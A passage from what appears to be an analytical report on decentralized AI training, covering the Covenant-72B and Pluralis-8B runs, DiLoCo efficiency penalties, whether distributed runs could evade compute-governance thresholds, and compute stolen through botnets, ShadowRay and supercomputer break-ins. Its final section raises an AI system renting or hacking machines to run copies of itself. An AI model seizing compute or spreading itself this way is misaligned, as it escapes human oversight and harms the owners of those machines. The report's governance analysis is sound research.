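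Covenant-72B was much more successful. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 was better on several other tests, including HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text (84.3% against 80.6%). But developers have learned a lot about choosing training data since Llama 2 came out in 2023, so better data could be making up for harm from the compressed updates. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in a single cluster, but nobody appears to have done that at this size. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) says that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it seems old-fashioned now.

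Covenant-72B, the largest pretraining run over the internet, had at least 70 participants, but on average only 17 took part in each update. Those 17 had about 135 B200s, which together were about as fast as 340 H100s, or slightly faster than Princeton's cluster for AI research. A well-funded university could manage a run of about that size in one building. Covenant-72B's training compute was roughly a thousandth of the 5e26 FLOP in the example run.

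### Claims of larger runs

Several companies have announced runs with more parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of how much training took place. Orion-100B had 100 billion parameters, yet Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Covenant-72B was trained on a thousand times as many tokens. Cruz presents Orion as a test of the system, not an attempt to produce a useful model.

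In one test, Macrocosmos split a model into 16 stages, each on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and ran three copies of each stage. Excluding synchronization, the system trained at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached in one data center. Sixteen rented A100s, enough for one copy of the model, cost about $20 an hour. The test has some value, but the typical machine could upload at 856 megabits a second, many times faster than a home connection, and no strangers took part.

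0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit a second. The company claims less on its website, where it calls its system, DiLoCoX, a training framework and contrasts it with Covenant-72B, which it describes as a working model that anyone can download. In March 2026, 0G said it had begun training the 107-billion-parameter model again in public and would release it when finished.

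BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans for a trillion-parameter run on Subnet 3, the part of the Bittensor network that hosted the Covenant-72B run. No result has appeared. Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest completed pretraining run over the internet by training compute.

### A run that did use gaming cards

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence that ordinary graphics cards can take part in pretraining. In 2026, 330 contributor nodes, most with consumer cards, trained the model for 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, while the system kept processing about 170,000 tokens a second. For each unit of available computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Pluralis had run a smaller public test earlier with a 7.5-billion-parameter model, combining SWARM with its own compression,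 according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

A typical home couldn't have joined even this run. Pluralis required a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds and a connection of at least 200 megabits a second, because in its tests the averaging between machines failed much more often at 50 or 100 megabits. The US standard for broadband requires an upload speed of only 20 megabits a second. Pluralis also kept the first and last stages of the model on its own cloud machines. The last stage does the most computing, since it calculates a score for every possible next token, and a slow machine there would hold up all the others.

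Avraham and colleagues used smaller models to test how well the system tolerated machines that differed in speed or failed. Training still worked when the fastest machines were ten times faster than the slowest. Quality began to fall when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, but it recovered once the system removed machines that kept failing.

Pluralis-8B used about an eighteenth of the training compute of Covenant-72B. At the pace of the Pluralis-8B run, its contributors' machines and Pluralis's own would need more than 2,000 years to perform 5e26 FLOP.

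## How large could a run over the internet become, and what would be lost?

A frontier run over the internet would need far more machines than any internet run has used so far. Adding them creates two problems. The model learns less from the same amount of computing as the number of copies being trained grows, and somebody has to find the extra machines.

### The cost of more copies

The most thorough measurements come from Google. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues used DiLoCo to train models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight copies of each model synchronizing every 30 steps. They also trained each model in the ordinary way on the same number of tokens, 20 per parameter. The table gives DiLoCo's change in loss relative to ordinary training. Loss measures how badly a model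 predicts text it hasn't seen.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

These differences look small, but loss falls so slowly with extra computing that even 1% is expensive to make up. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

L = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

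where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of N. To cancel the harm from M copies, a developer therefore has to multiply the compute by M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.236. For eight copies, that is a factor of 1.6. This is close to the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI took from the same experiments.

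Epoch AI then extended its figure to 10,000 nodes. Going from 1 node to 10,000 means multiplying by eight about 4.4 times. If each multiplication by eight increases the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, the network would need 1.5^4.4, or about 6, times as much training compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. The fitted formula gives a factor of about 9, because the small difference between 1.5 and 1.6 at eight copies compounds over the extrapolation.

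A copy of a large model may occupy many machines, so nodes and copies are not always the same. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 200 RTX 4090s per copy. The million cards in the earlier calculation for the example run would hold 5,000 copies, for which Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 5. Adding cards to make up for the loss would also add copies, which would increase the penalty. The total comes to nearly eight million cards, not counting any loss from splitting the model between machines.

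### Why the extrapolation may be wrong

Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight copies, and thousands would probably run into trouble because the copies divide one batch of data between them at each step. If 10,000 copies share a batch of four million tokens, each gets 400, which is less than a page of text. Larger batches would help, and the best batch size in the experiments increased with the number of copies. But if that trend continued, the best batch for 10,000 copies would be only 23 times as large as for one copy, so each would process about 1/440 as much data per step as a copy training alone.

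Small batches give noisy gradients, and averaging across copies doesn't remove all the harm. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trace part of the problem to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Suppose the gradient for one parameter is +3 in one copy and −1 in another. Ordinary training averages them to +1 before applying the optimizer, so the parameter moves. In DiLoCo, each copy applies the optimizer before the averaging. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, so on the first step both copies move the parameter by the same amount in opposite directions. Averaging then cancels the two moves.

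The few experiments with more copies suggest that Epoch AI's factor of 6 could be too low. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested DiLoCo with up to 128 copies and found that it got steadily worse as copies were added. Their improved version, IsoLoCo, prevents a few strong directions from dominating the averaged update, but with 128 copies it still did 9.7% worse than ordinary training. The formula from Charles and colleagues implies that even the original DiLoCo should raise the loss by only about 6% with that many copies.

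That comparison is somewhat unfair to DiLoCo because the model had only 178 million parameters and Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at 524,000 tokens, which left each of the 128 workers with about 4,100. Better optimizers also help. Belilovsky and colleagues tested several with 8 to 96 copies of the model, and the best had as much as 6% less degradation at 96 copies than existing methods.

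The main reason for optimism is that larger models lose less when training is split across several copies. If we convert the losses reported by Charles and colleagues into compute with their formula, training eight copies instead of one takes about 2.2 times as much compute for the smallest model, but 1.3 times as much for the largest. In the later experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained with eight learners also matched ordinary training on text tests. Belilovsky and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data came closer to ordinary training.

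The penalty stopped shrinking in two larger models that Charles and colleagues trained with four copies. The loss was 0.18% higher than with ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. They had predicted the settings for these models instead of tuning them, which may explain the result.

Evidence also conflicts on how often large models need to synchronize. Charles and colleagues found that long intervals harmed larger models less than smaller ones, but they tested nothing longer than 300 steps. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, lengthening the interval from 100 steps to 1,000 made little difference to a model of 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both findings could be right if large models tolerate intervals of a few hundred steps but not a thousand. This matters for home connections, which need the longest intervals.

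### Multiplying the penalties

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could get around rules that depend on detecting large clusters. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His model estimates the efficiency of a whole run by multiplying up to four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each source of loss.

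| Penalty | What causes it | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent synchronization | Copies drift apart between averages | About 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Compression | Updates lose detail when workers shrink them | 0.99 |
| Divergence between copies | Averaging many different copies gives a worse update | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Split layers | Machines compress the results they pass to one another | 0.56 for eight stages, in a cautious case |

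Divergence usually matters most. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies go down neighboring valleys, the point halfway between them may be on the hill that separates the valleys. The model assumes that this happens less in larger AI models, as the Google experiments suggest.

For a model with 250 billion parameters that synchronizes every 50 steps, the first penalty is about 0.91, or 0.90 after multiplying by 0.99 for compression. Over the full range for divergence, the overall efficiency is between 0.14 and 0.81, so the run would need 1.2 to 7 times as much training compute as an ordinary one, even without splitting layers. Epoch AI's factor of 6 is near the high end of this range.

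Rahman also applies a penalty for limited memory. Small nodes can hold only small models, so a developer with a lot of computing power has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. Splitting the model across nodes avoids this but adds the fourth penalty.

The main uncertainty is that Rahman models runs much larger than the experiments behind his estimates. He fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times more copies and to models 10 to 300 times larger. In one large example, cautious assumptions about split layers halve the useful computing. The value of 0.99 for compression is also weakly supported, because it relies on Covenant-72B, which has no fair comparison model.

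Some of the other assumptions favor the developer. Rahman assumes a supply of tens of trillions of different tokens and lets a run last up to two years. The two-year limit comes from a formula that sets the longest sensible run at one divided by the combined growth rates of hardware, software and spending. The formula gives 4.5 months at today's rates, but Rahman gets two years by supposing that strict regulation has slowed all three.

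Rahman concludes that training over the internet could produce models above every compute threshold in existing or proposed rules, although at a cost that developers would find unattractive today. He considers this general finding robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 1e26 FLOP. The highest threshold he considers is also 1e26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used in the example run, so a developer could exceed every threshold and still be well behind the frontier.

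### Could anyone gather enough machines?

In late 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found was Templar, which Covenant AI used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated its useful speed at 9e17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a frontier data center. To judge how much larger such a network could grow, Epoch AI compared it with Folding@home and Bitcoin, two older projects that had attracted huge numbers of machines. Folding@home volunteers lent their computers to simulate the movements of proteins for medical research. Bitcoin pays the owners of specialized machines to secure a digital currency.

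| Point of comparison | Size | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, late 2025 | 9e17 FLOP/s | 8e24 | 1.6% |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43e18 FLOP/s | 2e25 | 4% |
| Frontier data center, late 2025 | 3e20 FLOP/s | 2.6e27 | 5 times as much |
| AI site for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | $30 billion | 3e27 | 6 times as much |

Epoch AI's figure for Templar looks high. The participants in an average Covenant-72B update had hardware equivalent to about 340 H100s, which would perform 1.2e17 useful operations a second at 35% utilization. Epoch AI may have counted more machines or assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic. With the lower figure, a frontier data center has about 2,500 times Templar's computing power, instead of 300 times.

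Folding@home peaked briefly in 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the peak at 1.2e18 FLOP/s, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure. About 42,000 RTX 4090s at 35% utilization would now match even the higher figure, so a training network could plausibly reach that size. Epoch AI compares 2e25 FLOP to the training compute of GPT-4 and other models of its generation, but doesn't account for the efficiency penalty in that comparison. If 200 cards shared each copy of the model, the network would have about 210 copies, and Epoch AI's own rule would reduce the 2e25 FLOP to the equivalent of about 7e24, roughly twice what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

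Folding@home also had an easier task, because each volunteer's computer worked on its own small piece of a simulation and sent back the result without having to keep up with thousands of others. A home computer with little memory or a slow connection could still contribute, but it would be of little use for pretraining.

Bitcoin's size suggests that payment attracts far more equipment than goodwill does. Epoch AI estimated the value of the network's machines and buildings from the costs of one mining company, IREN, which spends $30 million for every billion billion attempts per second of mining speed. The whole network was about 943 times that fast, which puts its value at just under $30 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the same money would buy an AI site of about 0.8 gigawatts, enough for several runs like the example at once.

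Long makes a much bolder comparison, based on electricity. Bitcoin mining used about 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts, or about 14 times the power capacity of Colossus 2. But because AI hardware costs roughly 20 times as much per watt as mining equipment, all the equipment in the Bitcoin network is worth less than Colossus 2, which cost $47 billion. Money is the better measure here, because mining chips can't train AI models and their owners would have to buy AI chips.

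A training network could instead use AI chips that already exist. Epoch AI thinks many of them could be idle for long periods, but the few companies that own most of them have little reason to lend them to a rival project. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, wrote in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over several sites.

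### When would the networks catch up?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI estimated that frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger in December 2025 and calculated that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, in the middle of 2031. Five years is closer, since 4^5 is 1,024, which would move the date to the end of 2030.

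The date depends heavily on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20 times a year if it took about four and a half years, but only 14 times a year if it took five. At the slower rate, catching up would take six and a half years.

Growth has since fallen far below either rate. The largest run on Epoch AI's 2025 list, Consilience 40B, used 2.9e23 FLOP. Growth of 20 times a year would have brought the record to about 6e24 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B, still the largest completed run, used only 4.8e23. One slow year doesn't prove that the trend is over, because a single large project could bring the record back to the trend. But Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so even if growth returned to the old rates, runs over the internet wouldn't catch up with the frontier until late 2031. If the frontier has reached 2.5e27 FLOP, as its own trend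 suggests, they would catch up in early 2033.

The networks would probably run out of machines before then. Epoch AI concluded from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, leaving room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But the current rate is 20-fold a year, at which a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with the frontier was closing. Correcting the error strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because their growth would end sooner.

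### Why the experts disagree

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology in a later analysis, and Long, who works at Pluralis, sees "no core technical blocker", but these assessments do not all concern the same kind of machine.

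| Source | Machines in question | Main difficulty | Could a run reach the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, in Transformer | Ordinary computers | Slow and unreliable connections | Almost impossible |
| Epoch AI | Any nodes on the internet, including small data centers | Gathering enough of them | Technically likely, but not this decade |
| Long | Consumer hardware whose owners receive payment | Unfinished research and recruitment | Yes, and it could overtake central clusters |
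| Rahman | Hardware that one wealthy developer owns and spreads out | Lower efficiency and higher cost | Yes, at a price |

Erdil's view has held up fairly well for home computers. Compression and infrequent synchronization have weakened his argument about slow connections, but even Pluralis-8B, the best case for consumer cards, required connections much faster than many homes have. Epoch AI's more favorable judgment depends on combining several methods that developers have mostly tested separately or at small scale. Rahman assumes a developer who can afford to buy all the hardware and doesn't need to recruit anyone, so his results are little evidence of what volunteers could do.

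Long has a commercial interest in the answer, because Pluralis wants to build a publicly owned competitor to the big AI companies and needs people to believe this is possible. He argues that home machines need no cooling plant, can use cheap electricity and don't have to be busy all the time. He also thinks price matters less than quality, since customers will choose the best model and a large enough network could train it.

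The efficiency penalty undermines the argument that gaming cards would be cheaper than rented H100s. Electricity for one million gaming cards would cost $180 million over the 100 days, or about $180 per card, far less than the $1.2 billion rent for 165,000 H100s. But Epoch AI's rule implies nearly eight million cards. Their electricity alone would cost $1.4 billion, and the network would also have to pay their owners something. Cheaper electricity would reduce the bill, but a small network can't yet offer customers a better model to justify the expense.

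Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and claims that developers have already answered every major objection to decentralized training. It compares big data centers to mainframes, which lost out to personal computers. But personal computers succeeded because each was useful by itself, whereas the machines in a training network must work closely together on one job, which a data center does better. The article's two main examples, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B, were far below the frontier.

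### Large companies linking their own sites

Large AI companies also train models across several locations, but they don't rely on the ordinary internet. Google split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel has said that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

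Electricity is the reason to spread a training run across many sites, since a few hundred megawatts in each of many places are easier to find than several gigawatts in one. To test how far this could go, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. It could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as the example run.

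Such a network could use ordinary data parallelism and average the gradients after every step. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each step. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. If each link carries 6 million gigabits a second, the sites can exchange their gradients in about 220 milliseconds, adding less than 5% to the training time. The copies of the model stay identical, so the company avoids the loss of quality that comes with DiLoCo.

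Each of those links would be 100 million times faster than the 60-megabit home connection in Epoch AI's other calculations. Even a business connection of 10 gigabits a second could synchronize a model of only about 560 million parameters within a second. Yet the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, each with hundreds of megawatts of power. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get enough electricity, because one site is easier to run and doesn't need permits for cables across several states.

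## How much computing power could be taken by hacking?

Hackers can use other people's chips without paying for them or persuading the owners to lend them. They have taken over millions of household devices, thousands of servers running AI software, and some of Europe's largest research supercomputers, but few of these machines were useful for training. The table converts the best-documented cases into H100-equivalents and compares them with the 165,000 H100s needed to finish the example run of 5e26 FLOP in 100 days.

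| Case | Machines | Assumed speed | H100-equivalents | Share of 165,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 botnet, 2014 to 2022 | Millions of home PCs, taken here as 5 million | 500 billion FLOP/s each | 2,500 | 1.5% |
| Kimwolf botnet, 2025 to 2026 | 2 million TV boxes and smart TVs | 100 billion FLOP/s each | 200 | 0.1% |
| XCPE botnet, 2026 | 1.3 million TV boxes | 100 billion FLOP/s each | 130 | 0.08% |
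| One cluster in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, 2025 | More than 1,000 servers | Estimated from rental price | At most 50 | 0.03% |
| SuperMUC supercomputer, Germany, 2020 | 300,000 processor cores | 200 billion FLOP/s per core | 60 | 0.04% |
| ARCHER supercomputer, UK, 2020 | 120,000 processor cores | 200 billion FLOP/s per core | 24 | 0.01% |

The speeds are rough assumptions, because investigators usually count devices without recording how fast they are. The table also overstates the computing power hackers could use, because it assumes every machine is switched on and free to work at full speed all day.

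### Botnets of household devices

A botnet is a network of hacked devices that one party controls. Of the botnets in the table, 911 S5 probably had the most useful computers, because it consisted of home PCs running Windows. Its operators infected millions of these PCs between 2014 and July 2022, according to the indictment summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. The alleged administrator, YunHe Wang, received about $99 million from 2018 onward.

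Wang's customers paid for internet addresses, not computing power. They sent their traffic through the infected PCs so that it seemed to come from ordinary homes, which helped them commit fraud. Investigators began to focus on 911 S5 after criminals used its addresses to place about 2,525 fraudulent orders with an online store for the US military.

Kimwolf grew much faster but ran on weaker devices. It appeared in October 2025, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). It took over more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand smart TVs and set-top boxes, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). Its operators sold access to customers who wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. These attacks were among the largest ever recorded, so network companies were almost certain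 to notice them.

In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three similar botnets. The four had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly items such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

The newest large case is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that came with malicious software. Google and its partners dismantled it in November 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The operators used the boxes for advertising fraud and, as 911 S5 did, to sell internet addresses. Google expected the takedown to cut off at least 10 million other compromised devices, including healthcare equipment and karaoke machines.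 If each of those were as fast as a TV box, the whole collection would amount to about 1,100 H100-equivalents.

Botnets have a great deal of bandwidth in total. The Hacker News reports that an attack in November 2025 reached 31.4 terabits a second for 35 seconds, and that the network company Cloudflare attributed it to Kimwolf and a related botnet. If 2 million devices took part, each sent about 16 megabits a second, which is less than the 20 megabits the US requires of a broadband connection. That is plenty for an attack, because every device sends its traffic to the same target and needs nothing back, but in training the speed of each connection matters more than the total.

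### Why device counts mislead

A router or camera has only enough processing power for its own job. A TV box has more, but one with 2 gigabytes of memory can't hold even the original 2017 Transformer during training, because that model's 213 million parameters need about 2.6 gigabytes at 12 bytes each. Each copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need all the memory of more than 2,400 such boxes, leaving none for their normal software.

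Botnet counts can also be much higher than the number of devices available at any one time. SocksEscort, another botnet that sold internet addresses, infected 369,000 devices over about 16 years but had only around 8,000 routers in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026). That is about 2% of the lifetime total.

Counting internet addresses causes a similar problem, because a home's address can change from day to day. Researchers at the Chinese security team XLab took over one of the Kimwolf botnet's control addresses in December 2025 and saw 2.7 million addresses connect in three days, but no more than 1.83 million in a single day. They estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, according to CyberInsider's *Kimwolf botnet infected 1.8 million Android TV boxes worldwide*. The 19 million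 addresses linked to 911 S5 are therefore a poor guide to how many PCs it controlled.

A botnet of gaming computers would be far more powerful than any of these. Suppose hackers controlled 5 million home PCs today, one in ten had a graphics card a third as fast as an RTX 4090, and each PC was on for eight hours a day. Together, the cards would provide an average of about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what the example run needs.

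Much of that would be lost in training. If each card had 12 gigabytes of memory, one copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to be split across cards in about 400 homes. The cards switched on at any moment could hold around 400 copies. Under Epoch AI's rule for the efficiency lost by training many copies, their useful total would be about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Slow connections would reduce it further. Folding@home's volunteers left their computers running on purpose, but the owner of a hacked PC may turn it off at any time.

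### Exposed AI servers and cloud accounts

Servers that run AI software are better targets because some contain the right chips. The best-known attacks on them are the ShadowRay campaigns, in which hackers took over computers running Ray, a free program for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray's developers intended it for closed networks, but many users left it open to the internet. According to TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet*, hackers compromised thousands of servers in the first campaign, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024.

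*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo Security, discovered it in November 2025. The hackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency without the owners' permission (cryptojacking), but they also stole data and attacked websites. When the code-hosting service GitHub removed one of their accounts, they opened another within two hours.

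Oligo found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but some were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attacks, and only some of the rest were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger. It doesn't say how many AI chips were involved. If the exposed servers averaged one A100 each, they would total about 73,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what the example run needs, and they would belong to a huge number of unconnected owners.

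The largest hijacked cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than 1,000 machines and would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent. That is less than 50 cents an hour per machine, and they price a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines can't have had one. Even if the entire rental price were for A100s, the cluster would have had about 150 of them, equivalent to roughly 50 H100s. The example run would need 3,300 clusters like this.

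Some compromised machines also held login details for their owners' cloud accounts. A hacker who controls such an account can start new machines at the owner's expense. These machines could have fast connections, unlike those in a botnet, but the hacker can only rent what the provider has available. Running 64 H100s for a month would cost the victim about $140,000 at $2.95 per chip-hour and provide 5.8e22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of INTELLECT-1. A company with a large cloud budget might not notice until the bill arrived.

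Hacking on a larger scale would be much easier to notice, because the 165,000 H100s for the example run would add almost $12 million a day to the victims' bills. No ordinary account could start that many chips without negotiating with the provider, and a hacker who split the work among hundreds of accounts would get hundreds of small clusters with slow connections between them.

### The supercomputer break-ins of 2020

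In May 2020, hackers broke into many research supercomputers in Germany and other European countries, as RWTH Aachen's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) confirmed. Their targets included JUWELS at Jülich and systems at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, whose main machine is SuperMUC, according to SecurityWeek.

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose supercomputer, Balena, had 3,000 processor cores. A warning reached Bath late on May 11, and on the afternoon of May 13 the system administrator concluded that hackers had compromised Balena. Staff took it offline within an hour. They later treated May 3 as the start of the attack, so the hackers had access for about ten days at most. Balena returned to service on May 22.

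Bath learned of the attack from other centers rather than from strange behavior on its own machine. Jülich's warning had passed through the German and British branches of the manufacturer Cray to ARCHER in Edinburgh, and later reached other British universities. Davenport criticizes how slowly the news spread, and some of the Bath team's emails about the attack went to spam.

The hackers' motive remains uncertain. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centers, said mining software had affected some of the targets. But the University of Edinburgh called reports of mining on ARCHER incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects mining may have been cover for something else. EGI's security team described two incidents that might not have been connected.

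These supercomputers were expensive but would have been poor at training AI models. ARCHER cost £43 million, yet on the table's assumptions it was only as fast as three eight-chip H100 servers, because its processors were built for general scientific work. A similar break-in now could be more useful. Ten days on a university cluster of 300 H100s, the size of Princeton's, would provide 9e22 FLOP, which is one and a half times the amount used to train INTELLECT-1 but less than a five-thousandth of the example run.

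### Why mining is easier than training

To mine a cryptocurrency, a computer repeatedly guesses numbers in search of one that meets a mathematical condition. The guesses don't depend on one another, so a million slow machines can work separately and send in their results whenever they find something. Miners usually join a pool, which shares the reward according to how much work each has done. If the owner of a hacked machine turns it off, the hacker loses only that machine's future income.

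Machines in a training run have to keep exchanging updates. Even one of Covenant-72B's compressed updates would take 13 minutes to upload over a home connection of 20 megabits a second. A cryptocurrency miner sends very little data by comparison.

Wrong results are also a bigger problem in training than in mining. A mining pool can check a result almost instantly and reject it if it is wrong, but a faulty training update can damage the model that all the machines share. A hacker would have to check the updates, as Covenant-72B did, because the hacked machines may be overheating or infected with other malware.

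Hackers also can't count on keeping the machines they take. In the ShadowRay attacks, several groups fought over the same servers and shut down one another's mining programs, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. A training run can resume on other machines from a saved copy, but unlike mining, which can use almost any processor, it needs replacements with enough memory and a fast enough connection.

Mining cryptocurrency and training a model both keep a computer busy, which can give a hacker away. Selling its internet address is easier to overlook. In *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a member of a university physics lab describes noticing unusually heavy processor use on one computer and finding a mining program that had run for about two days. If hackers trained a model on a gaming PC all day, the owner would have a hot, noisy computer that was too slow for games and added about $1.80 a day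 to the electricity bill.

Nobody has reported that the hackers in any of these cases trained a large model. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because criminals have had easier ways to make money. Wang allegedly earned $99 million without needing the PCs to do much computing. The public also hears only about break-ins that somebody discovers, and even the people who responded to the 2020 attacks don't fully know what the hackers were doing. Still, a hacker who wanted to train a frontier model would have to solve all the problems of training over the internet and also avoid being caught.

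### Taking over one very large cluster

A hacker could avoid slow connections by taking over a frontier developer's own cluster. None of the cases above comes close to this, but at 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform 4.5e25 FLOP in a day, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It could complete the example run in eleven days, only slightly longer than hackers may have had access to Balena.

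Owners of large clusters have much stronger reasons to notice than a university does. At $2.95 per H100-hour, Colossus 2 provides about $100 million worth of computing a day. SpaceXAI and its tenants would see their jobs stop and immediately look for the cause. Staff could end the attack by disconnecting the network or cutting the power, even if they didn't yet understand it.

Using idle chips would avoid displacing other users, but few chips are idle in such a tight market. Idle chips also draw much less electricity than busy ones, so power and cooling operators would see much of the run's 280 megawatts of demand appear with no job to explain it.

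A smaller theft over a longer period is harder to rule out. One percent of Colossus 2 for 100 days would also provide about 4.5e25 FLOP. The stolen computing time would be worth $1 million a day, which is a lot to lose without noticing, but some owners overlooked heavy unauthorized use in the ShadowRay attacks. When Oligo found the hijacked cluster of more than 1,000 machines, 60% of it was running at full load. Frontier developers are short of chips, so they probably watch them more closely. The example run would need 11% of Colossus 2 for 100 days, and it is hard to believe that the owner and tenants would not notice losing that much capacity for so long.

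The hackers would also have to run the training job without help from the people who maintain the cluster. With 165,000 chips, a part might fail every 18 minutes, and the hackers couldn't ask for repairs. They would also have little time to test their software on unfamiliar equipment.

A group capable of all this would probably do better to steal a finished model. Copying a model takes far less time than training one and doesn't interrupt the cluster's normal work. The ShadowRay hackers had access to some of their victims' models, and one server exposed 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. If hackers could reach a developer's best model in the same way, they would have a frontier model without needing any chips to train it.

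## Could an AI system gather the computing power by itself?

An AI system that can operate a computer could in principle rent or hack other computers without a person directing it. Researchers have discussed this possibility since at least 2012, usually as a way for an AI to run more copies of itself. Running copies takes far less hardware than training a new model, so an AI system could spread to many machines and still have far too little computing power for a frontier training run.

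### The argument from copying

People take two or three decades to become productive workers. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, pointed out that software with a person's abilities could be copied without that delay, and that the only cost of another copy would be the hardware to run it. The software could buy or hack that hardware.

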